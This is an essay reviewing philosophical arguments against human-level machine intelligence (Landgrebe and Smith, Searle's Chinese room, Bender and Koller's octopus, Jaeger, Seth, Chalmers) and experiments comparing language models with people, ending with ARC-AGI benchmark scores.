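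Children acquire language, and much else, from a limited sample of what the people around them say and do, which gives some reason to think that human behaviour is learnable. Ingenia may use any method. If brains compute, as the proof assumes, that includes the method a child's brain uses, with all its inborn biases. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would seem to rule out children's learning too.

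Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, makes a related point about evolution, a physical process that has already produced organisms that use language. If no process could tractably do this, either the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened. The comparison is looser than the one with children, because evolution did not have to match a pattern of behaviour fixed in advance.

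Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing AI systems fail to meet the theorem's low standard. This is hard to believe, because chatbots routinely give sensible answers to questions, whereas a random string of letters is almost never a sensible answer. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem describes what happens as situations grow without limit, so no finite number of successes contradicts it. But then the theorem doesn't predict failure at any particular size, including the size of the situations people face.

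Even a sound version of the theorem would apply to reproducing what people do, and a program could design a good drug without working as a chemist does. A broader complexity argument is that machines will gain little over people because both face the same intractable problems. The essayist Gwern finds this highly unlikely because it leaves out extra resources, constant factors (one method may be a thousand times faster than another even if both slow down at the same rate as problems grow) and the large benefits a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

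### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think the obstacle to matching human intelligence is a lack of models, which no amount of computing power would supply. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that an AGI would have to be able to converse about anything, and that a computer can do only what a mathematical model describes. They held that human dialogue fits no known type of model and is too varied for any set of training data to cover. They also argued that speakers leave much of their meaning unsaid, so a program couldn't recover it from the words alone.

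They added that no program, from ELIZA in the 1960s to Siri and Alexa, had come close to emulating dialogue. Large language models soon made this a poor example. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023) does not think that ChatGPT understands what it produces, but accepts that its responses are arguably appropriate to any given conversation.

Landgrebe and Smith gave a more general version of the argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), and restated it and answered objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They describe the brain and its surroundings as complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their environment, behave differently in different contexts, and have no fixed range of possible states. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited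 purposes. They argue that because computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, no computer can reproduce the behaviour of a system that nobody can adequately model.

### Ergodicity

The argument's central formal claim is that complex systems are not ergodic. A system is defined here by a set of possible states, a probability for each region of states, and a rule that moves the system from one state to the next while leaving those probabilities unchanged. It is ergodic if every region that it can neither enter nor leave has a probability of 0 or 1. This means the states can't be divided into two regions, each with a probability above 0, that the system never moves between.

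George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system, the average of a quantity over one long history equals its average over all possible states. One die thrown many times averages about 3.5, as do many dice thrown once. But if each person draws a coin from a bag holding one two-headed and one two-tailed coin, tosses it for the rest of the day and then returns it, about half of all tosses across many people come up heads, while each person sees only heads or only tails. This process is not ergodic, so the average across people does not predict what any one person will see.

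Landgrebe and Smith use an example from Ole Peters in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor across gamblers is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 percent a round. But over many rounds a typical gambler wins about as often as he loses, and a win and a loss together multiply his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. This is equivalent to multiplying it by √0.9, or about 0.949, each round, a loss of about 5 percent. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the median gambler ends with about 52 cents, but a few enormous winners raise the expected wealth to about $13,150.

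Training adjusts an AI program until it makes few errors on a set of examples. Its error rate on those examples is a reliable guide to its error rate in use only if the cases it meets in use come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data don't capture. For example, a spam filter trained on emails that people have marked as spam may do worse when spammers change their methods.

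This is a weakness of systems that learn from data, and a good reason to expect more errors in unfamiliar conditions. But a program may still succeed without a guarantee that it will, because what it has learned may hold outside its training distribution, and its developers can retrain it when conditions change.

Non-ergodicity by itself also doesn't prevent modelling. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet simple arithmetic gives both its average and its typical result. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurring patterns. Their case therefore depends on how far the world lacks such patterns. Some are missing, which is why share prices are hard to predict, but grammar and the strength of steel change slowly or not at all.

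### Universal approximation and the simulation of physics

Defenders of AI sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. It concerns a neural network with one layer of units between input and output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function σ. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' results, g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b), where A and C contain the adjustable weights and b contains the adjustable constants.

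The theorem is that such a network, with enough units, can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like on a closed and bounded range of inputs. A later version requires only that σ is continuous and not a polynomial. The intuition for an S-shaped σ is that subtracting one S-curve from another slightly to its left leaves a bump, and enough bumps of different heights and positions can trace any continuous line. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can represent it.

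Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training on finite data will find them. They are right, and the theorem can't show that anyone will build an intelligent network. They also object that it covers only fixed functions on bounded ranges, whereas in nature both the range of inputs and the right response keep changing. This objection is weaker, because a function's input can include everything that has happened up to that point, as a chatbot's input includes the earlier part of a conversation. The same function can then respond differently in different contexts. The range of inputs a person receives over a lifetime is also bounded.

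A deeper objection to their view comes from physics. In 1985, David Deutsch proposed the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which is that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The closely related Deutsch-Wolfram thesis concerns approximate simulation by a Turing machine. Deutsch showed that ordinary Turing machines can't simulate quantum systems perfectly in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can. If the brain is a finite physical system, the argument goes, a quantum computer could calculate what it will do.

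Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that physics offers only incomplete models of nature. They add that the calculation needs the Hamiltonian and the starting state, which for a brain would mean describing some 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information. Nobody has such a description or could make the measurements. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they concede that they don't regard the dynamics of a complex system as uncomputable once they are known. Their claim is therefore that people can never obtain the necessary knowledge. Whether brain emulation would need to track every particle is a separate question.

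Their last answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But a living brain also follows only one history and can't fully predict its environment either. A simulated brain that responded to events as well as a living one would be intelligent by any ordinary standard.

### From "we cannot model the brain" to "no machine can be intelligent"

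Even if nobody ever has a complete mathematical model of the brain, that alone wouldn't prove that AGI is impossible. Rapaport finds the missing premise in Landgrebe and Smith's book, which states that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. He replies that most AI researchers only need to match human results, not duplicate the process behind them. There is also no standard human brain to copy, and people differ widely in intelligence, so a machine would count as human-level if it came anywhere within the human range.

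Rapaport also questions whether the modelling is impossible. A logical "cannot" requires a proof, like the one that no Turing machine solves the halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith claim this kind of impossibility, but Rapaport thinks they support it only with an "epistemic" cannot, meaning that nobody now knows how to do it. They write of "known" and "existing" mathematics, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to cast doubt on a sufficient breakthrough. Scholars might have been just as doubtful about physics before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus. A textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite, by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek, describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

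The demand for a complete model also sets a standard that people don't meet. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers have accidents, and Rapaport suggests asking whether the cars have fewer serious ones. A model that leaves things out can also be more useful than a complete one. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek: a balloonist doesn't need to know what each atom of gas in the balloon is doing, and would find the information distracting. Rapaport compares the whole argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He is unenthusiastic about language models himself, and expected them to need help from other methods, such as explicit programming of common sense. His objections show that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved AGI impossible, but leave open how hard it is to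 build.

Landgrebe and Smith may supply the best evidence against their own inference from the limits of mathematical modelling to the limits of machine intelligence. They say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this intelligence. As materialists, they accept that a physical object can do it. The brain does so without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, and evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why a machine must have such a model when a brain does not.

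Landgrebe and Smith might reply that a machine, unlike a brain, can do only what its algorithm specifies. But engineers don't write down a model of the task before they train a neural network. Training produces the model, and Landgrebe and Smith count language models as very large implicit models of this sort. They accept that these models, though partial, are very effective for writing software if people review the output carefully. The remaining disagreement is about how good a partial model can become, which has to be settled by evidence rather than by a general theorem about complex systems.

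Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction. They distrust current benchmarks, partly because models may have seen the questions in training, and they expect tests built from constantly renewed material to show that machines can't cope with sequences of words absent from their training data. Taken literally, the prediction is already false, because chatbots routinely respond sensibly to sentences that nobody has written before. A more plausible version is that machines will fail in new kinds of situations. People often fail in them too, so a fair test would have to give people and machines the same unfamiliar problems.

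## Arguments from meaning, life and consciousness

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build a machine with human intelligence. Other critics say a machine would lack something important even if it behaved just as people do. Some say it would not understand its own words, others that it would have no goals of its own or no conscious experience. Forecasts of capability depend on whether a machine that lacked these things would also fail at some task.

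### Searle's Chinese room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader will infer that he didn't eat it, and Schank's programs could answer questions of this sort too. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, rejected the claim that such a program understands the story. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. His target was "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, which is a form of computationalism. His thought experiment runs as follows:

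1. A man who knows no Chinese sits locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions.
2. He also has rules in English, which tell him how to match the Chinese symbols by their shapes and which symbols to pass back. The people outside call the rules "the program" and the symbols he returns "answers".
3. The rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.
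4. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
5. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, since it also only manipulates symbols by their shapes. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

Searle concludes that programs have syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) but no semantics (meaning). In his view, they lack intentionality, the property of being about something, as beliefs and sentences are.

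According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and his scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't know that a certain symbol means "hamburger". If someone says that a part of him understands Chinese, Searle replies that the only reason to think so is the quality of the answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers show understanding. But Searle's answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person doesn't, which is close to what the systems reply denies.

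In the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so its symbols have causal links to real objects. Searle responded by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he knows none of this and learns no Chinese from it. Searle also noted that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough by itself.

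In the brain simulator reply, the program copies the sequence of nerve firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the rules with water pipes whose connections correspond to synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The man opens and closes valves until the right answer comes out, and neither he nor the plumbing understands it. Searle thought the simulation would reproduce the pattern of firing but not the brain's causal power to produce understanding. He did not identify which features of the brain have this power, so his argument gives no way to tell which other machines might have it.

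### Simulating and duplicating

Searle thought that people who expect a program to understand confuse simulating a process with duplicating it. He compared simulated understanding to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet, and to simulated lactation, which produces no milk.

The comparison works for things whose value lies in their material, such as milk. A storm, likewise, is wet because it contains water. But if a computer simulates a pocket calculator adding 34 and 57, the answer is 91, which is as useful as the calculator's own. Searle could reply that neither device knows what "91" means, and he wrote that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". This may be right about minds, but much intellectual work produces something that, like a sum, can be as useful when it comes from a simulation. If a simulated chemist designed a molecule, a laboratory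 could make it.

The Chinese room argument gives no reason to expect machines to fail at any particular task, because Searle assumes in step 3 that the room answers as well as a native speaker. He even agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to believe it had a mind until we learned that it ran on a program. He also allowed that an artificial machine might think if it had the brain's causal powers, perhaps with a different chemistry.

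### Bender and Koller's octopus

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form, the observable part of language such as marks on a page, could never answer as well as Searle's room does. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to communicate. They define understanding as working out i from e. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a window, which is outside language, so they conclude that nobody can learn the relation from expressions alone.

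In their story, two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict one speaker's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send vague praise because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. When she is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful answer.

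Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One reply was to punch the bear and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and none of its five attempts gave eight. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

This prediction was wrong. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, cites work by Nayoung Lee and colleagues in which small language models learned to add. He compares the octopus to astronomers, who worked out from observations alone how the planets move. Many theories fit any set of observations, but a learner that prefers simple theories may still find the right one.

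Bender and Koller proposed two narrower tests. In one, a model that has read only Java code, with no examples of what any program does, has to run a program. Jin and Rinard ran a similar test in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). They trained a network to predict text consisting of 500,000 short programs that move a robot around a grid, each preceded by five examples of the grid before and after the program runs. Given new examples, the network wrote correct programs 92.4 percent of the time. From its internal activity, small classifiers could recover the robot's position and direction partway through a program, which the training text never showed, and whether an obstacle was in the way, with up to about 82 percent accuracy. The classifiers did worse when Jin and Rinard retrained them on altered meanings for the commands, which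 suggests that the network had learned the real ones. The before-and-after grids make this test easier than the original. Bender and Koller count such examples as partial grounding, or contact with something beyond form, although the network received the grids as more text to predict.

In the other test, a model receives a large amount of text and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must then answer a question about a picture. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) used a language model and a vision model that had been trained separately. Both models represent cats as more similar to dogs than to aeroplanes, so a program can search for the pairing of words with groups of pictures that makes the two patterns of similarity agree best. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) report in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that this method labelled 51.1 percent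 of images correctly on ten categories, against 10 percent by chance. The results depend heavily on the choice of categories, but they show that text and unconnected photographs contain some information about which words go with which things, contrary to what Bender and Koller thought.

Today's chatbots can add and give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't refute the octopus argument, because they are trained on more than text, often including images and people's ratings of their answers, and Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from suitable extra data.

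The argument can also be read in a way that no test could refute. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that if "meaning" is by definition a link to something outside language, a text-only system lacks it however well it translates, even if it has a detailed internal model of the world. The argument then implies nothing about how well the system can do tasks carried out wholly in language. Bender and Koller come close to this position when they say that if text-only translation became accurate enough, it might show that translating doesn't require understanding.

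Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove a more exact limit. Let M be what a speaker means, U the words used and C the context, which covers everything else, including the earlier conversation. Let H stand for uncertainty, measured in bits. Then

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning given only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even with the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context removes. Mandarin speakers, for example, often leave out pronouns, so a sentence may not specify who went home. If the words leave eight people equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits, and no reader of that sentence alone, however well trained, can be right more than one time in eight on average.

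A person who sees only the sentence faces the same limit. Because of this limit, software should fail at any task whose answer depends on facts missing from its input, but those facts can be supplied, for instance through a camera or the rest of the conversation. The octopus argument therefore gives no reason to expect a permanent gap in ability.

### Jaeger on organisms and algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Jaeger (2023) describes three differences between living things and algorithms. The first is that organisms make themselves. A cell produces the proteins and membranes that maintain the conditions for producing more of them, and it dies if it stops. Staying alive is therefore a goal that nobody gave it. An algorithm's goals come from outside, and people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works.

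The second difference is embodiment. Engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, but in a cell the two produce each other. Genes specify the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes get their working shape by folding, a physical process that the genes do not encode.

Finally, algorithms work in a "small world", where every problem has a defined starting point, goal and set of possible steps. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce or misleading and they must first work out what the problem is. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this. To define a problem, it would have to identify what is relevant, which is itself a problem to define, and so on without end. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised related objections to AI from the 1970s.

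Unlike Searle, Jaeger names tasks at which he says algorithms cannot compete with people: setting their own goals, using common sense in real situations, handling ambiguous or ill-defined problems, and changing their frame of reference. He accepts that algorithms beat people at many well-defined tasks, including long mathematical proofs.

The lack of self-made goals limits performance less than one might expect. People often do excellent work on questions that someone else chose. A user can also let a machine choose the question, by telling it to find a promising one about a disease and investigate it. The machine would still be acting on the user's behalf, as Jaeger would say, but a cure it found would work just as well. Research depends on whether the machine chooses good questions, and we can't judge that from the origin of its goals.

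Embodiment doesn't obviously limit performance either. An animal grows its own eyes, whereas engineers have to give a robot its camera, but this difference doesn't show that the camera works any worse.

The problem of the large world is different, because a machine that couldn't tell what was relevant would fail at most real jobs. But Jaeger's regress assumes that a system must define what is relevant before it can respond to it. His own example of a bacterium suggests otherwise, since it swims towards nutrients without defining "relevant", using a mechanism that evolution gave it. Training can similarly make a network respond to some features of a situation and ignore others. Jaeger replies that nothing matters to an algorithm because it isn't alive. This may explain why nutrients matter to the bacterium, but it gives no reason to think a network would pick out the wrong features.

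Jaeger also writes that a purely syntactic system contains no double-entendres, yet chatbots explain puns and usually work out what a vague request means. He could call this mimicry, since he accepts that imitation can outdo people at particular tasks. Machines would then differ from people in how they do these tasks. His prediction is more plausible for long projects in which the aim is unclear and some of the information is false. Researchers could test it by giving people and machines the same vague brief and having judges compare the results without knowing who produced them.

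### Life as computation

Agüera y Arcas (2025), an AI researcher at Google, argues that organisms are computers, which Jaeger assumes they are not. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann concluded that anything able to build a copy of itself would need a coded description of itself, like the tape of a Turing machine, and a general-purpose constructor that reads the description and assembles the parts. The description must cover the constructor too, and the organism must be able to copy the description for its offspring. Biologists later found that cells work in much this way, with DNA as the tape and ribosomes, which assemble proteins, as constructors. Agüera y Arcas adds that von Neumann's constructor is a universal Turing machine whose symbols are molecules, and that life is therefore computational.

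He infers that different materials can perform the functions of living things. Cells can make ATP, the molecule that carries their energy, with or without oxygen, and the rest of the body can use it either way. A cochlear implant turns sound into nerve signals, as the inner ear does. The implant can't reproduce by itself, but neither can a kidney. On this view, silicon could in principle perform the functions that make up intelligence.

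The step from DNA to "life is computational" is doubtful. Cells do store and copy coded instructions, but it doesn't follow that everything they do is computation, and Jaeger's example of protein folding suggests that some of it isn't. The ATP example is also limited, because a cell needs real ATP and a simulation of either process would supply none. A substitute works only if it delivers what the rest of the system needs. Computers can deliver the answers and plans that people need from most intellectual work, and the electrical signals that a robot's limbs need, so Agüera y Arcas could be right about intelligence even if he is wrong about life. His view doesn't predict that machines will fail at any task, but we can't use it to judge how hard a particular function is to reproduce.

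### Consciousness and the replacement of neurons

*The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026) argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Seth, a neuroscientist, gives some of the biological background in his book *Being You* (2021). The brain helps keep the body alive by constantly predicting and regulating its state, such as its heartbeat and temperature. In Seth's view, emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from these predictions. If so, making software more intelligent would not by itself make it feel anything, because it has no living body to regulate.

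Everything we confidently regard as conscious is alive. This is weak evidence that consciousness requires life, because until recently everything that could hold a conversation was alive too.

Chalmers argued for the opposite view in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did and sends the same signals on, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the all-silicon brain at the end had no experiences, then they either vanished all at once, when a single neuron was replaced, or faded gradually. Chalmers thought it implausible that one neuron could make such a difference. But if experience faded, then at some stage the person would have only a dim experience of red while sincerely reporting a vivid one. The person would be thinking clearly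 yet be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers found this implausible too, and concluded that the experiences would most likely remain.

In another version, surgeons install a silicon copy of part of the brain alongside the original, with a switch between them. If the two produced different experiences, the person's experience of a red apple would change with each flip of the switch, but the person would never notice, because both would send the same signals to the rest of the brain.

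A critic can accept that people are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described a case he regarded as possible, in which experience shrinks as the chips replace neurons while outward behaviour stays the same. Another objection is that the chips may be impossible to make. Besides passing on signals, neurons use nutrients, release chemicals and change their connections, and if all these processes affect what neurons do, a perfect replacement might have to be alive. Chalmers's argument shows what would probably follow if such chips existed, but gives no evidence that they can be made.

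Neither side of this debate predicts a task that machines will fail. Chalmers stipulates that behaviour stays the same throughout his argument. Seth treats intelligence as separate from consciousness, and writes that AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways and "will surely get smarter still".

Seth's view implies that AI will fail at a task only if we add that the task requires consciousness. Agüera y Arcas identifies consciousness with the ability to model other minds, including their model of one's own, and says that AI assistants couldn't be helpful without it. He concludes that current models are conscious. Someone who agreed that modeling other minds requires consciousness but denied that software could be conscious would have to predict that chatbots will be bad at working out what people know and want. Every conversation in which a chatbot does this well is some evidence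 against holding both views, though it doesn't show which one is wrong.

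## Experiments that compare AI models with people

Experiments can measure how closely current models resemble people in their results, methods and the amount of data they need to learn. Most of the arguments from meaning and consciousness predict no observable failure, so experiments can't settle them.

### Passing for human

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's imitation game. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. In some games the model had instructions to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

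When told to adopt a persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators that it was the human in 73 percent of its games, and Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in 56 percent. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, did so in only 23 percent, so the interrogators weren't just guessing. Against GPT-4.5 they were right 27 percent of the time, far below the 70 percent in Turing's prediction. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of its games.

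Interrogators would pick a perfect imitator half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time, so they did notice some difference between it and real people, but took it as a sign of being human. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. A witness who didn't know something that any AI should know was usually a person, which made ignorance one of the more reliable clues. A machine therefore has to hide some of its abilities to pass, as Turing foresaw when he imagined one answering a sum slowly and incorrectly. The experiment is good evidence that models can imitate people in a short chat, but it measures little else.

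### Predicting people's choices

A more detailed comparison tests whether a model makes the same choices as people, including the poor ones. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues built for this purpose. They further trained a version of Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Given the instructions for an experiment and what a participant has done so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did, most of which cover a single type of task. It also made useful predictions for some tasks that were not in its training data.

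Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". Good predictions may reveal little about thought. For example, suppose people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and the better machine changes halfway through. A program that predicts each person will repeat their last choice will be right most of the time. But if the program plays the game itself, it will stay with one machine long after the odds have changed.

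Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore had Centaur do three tasks itself. In the first, one option paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the odds swapped after 50 turns. People usually change their choice within several turns of the swap. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama was worse at predicting choices in this game but switched in a more humanlike way. The choices to be predicted came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not real players, so this part of the study is a less direct comparison with people. The other two tasks used human data. In the second, people explored more when they had more turns left, and Centaur did not. The third was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players must work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Centaur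 had not been trained on that test and made substantially more errors than people.

Other critics suspected that Centaur mainly continues the pattern of a participant's earlier choices and ignores the task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this by training 14 smaller models on the same data. When they replaced what participants had seen and the feedback they had received with generic text, the models lost 75.7 percent of what they had learned and performed below chance, so they had been using the task's content. But on 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of the 14 did better than the best model without the extra training. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models estimate how predictable people are in familiar experiments but "explain nothing about how a choice is generated".

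Centaur's critics have a strong case against it as a theory of the mind. Their results matter less for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because a machine that doesn't make human mistakes may still do the task well. In the card test, however, Centaur failed to do the task.

### How a model adds

Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence of how it reaches an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a simplified copy of the network from parts that respond to recognisable things, such as numbers ending in 6, and mapped how these parts affect one another. To check the map, they suppressed the corresponding activity in the original model and observed how its answers changed.

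The model works along two routes at once:

1. One route estimates the size of the answer and arrives at roughly 92.
2. The other deals only with the final digits. It has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying 1. They think the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding during training.

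The study compared the model's addition with the method taught in school, not with human volunteers, so it does not show that the model adds or explains its work differently from people. People also estimate sums and remember that 6 and 9 make 15, and their reports of how they got an answer can be unreliable too. In 1998, the psychologists Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern found that most second-graders given problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which need no calculation, used the shortcut before they could report using it. The Anthropic researchers said that their tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The study does show that a model's explanation can be wrong even when its answer is right, which matters to anyone who relies on such explanations to check the model's work.

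### Comparisons with brain recordings

Other researchers compare activity inside models with activity in the brain. People read or hear sentences while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity, and the model processes the same sentences. The researchers fit a formula that predicts each brain measurement as a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, and test it on sentences they didn't use to fit it. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 language models in *The neural architecture of language* (2021). On some recordings, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that was not noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better.

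Part of this match may come from how the tests work. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined three widely used sets of brain recordings. Measurements taken close together in time resemble one another whatever the person is reading. If researchers randomly split neighbouring measurements between the fitting and testing groups, a formula can score well by exploiting this resemblance. Feghhi and colleagues found that a predictor based only on closeness in time could beat the language models under those conditions.

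Oh and Gobet cite work by Gao and colleagues in which larger models matched brain responses better, but models trained to follow instructions, which makes them more useful, did no better than models of the same size without that training. Even a perfect match would show only that the model contains the information needed to predict the brain's response, because two systems can represent a sentence in similar ways and do quite different things with it.

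### How much a learner needs

The clearest difference between people and models is how much language they learn from. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so most have heard fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as most children hear by 13.

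The ratio exaggerates the gap in some respects. Llama learned more than any 13-year-old knows, including several languages, programming and a vast number of facts. The child also sees and handles the things that people talk about, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, removes some of these differences by limiting training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Much of the text is transcribed speech or writing for children. One test uses pairs such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

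The organisers reported that, on the contest's tests, the winning models in 2023 outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The best entry in 2024 learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Entries that used more computation tended to score higher that year. None of the 2024 entries that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models. Entrants could make up for scarce data by training their models on the same text many times, which a child can't do. The 2025 contest therefore limited how much training entrants could do, and added a category in which a small model learns from the feedback of a larger one.

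A network can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. This is evidence that networks don't need trillions of words to learn grammar. But a model that judges the grammar of sentences well may still know little about the world and reason badly.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on an even more realistic source, 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with the words people spoke nearby. When given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. It had no built-in knowledge of language, and its training covered only about one percent of the child's waking hours. However, the words it learned were simple nouns such as "ball", and a two-year-old can do much more with a word than pick out a picture.

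### Puzzles without instructions

A model that needed a huge amount of text in training might still learn a new task quickly afterwards. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this ability. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but more complicated rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, says in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and 300 on one from the second.

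ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes on each level compared with how many the median person who completed it took, so trying everything at random earns a very low score.

Models did badly on each version of ARC-AGI at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the puzzles in the first version. ARC Prize (2025) reported single-digit scores for reasoning models when it launched ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize (2026) reported a frontier AI score of 0.26 percent when it launched ARC-AGI-3. The later scores here come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the 81.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

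| Test | Early AI score | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Below 10% (March 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, keeping only written notes between moves | 0.26% (March 2026) | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, keeping earlier reasoning between moves | No early score | 100% |

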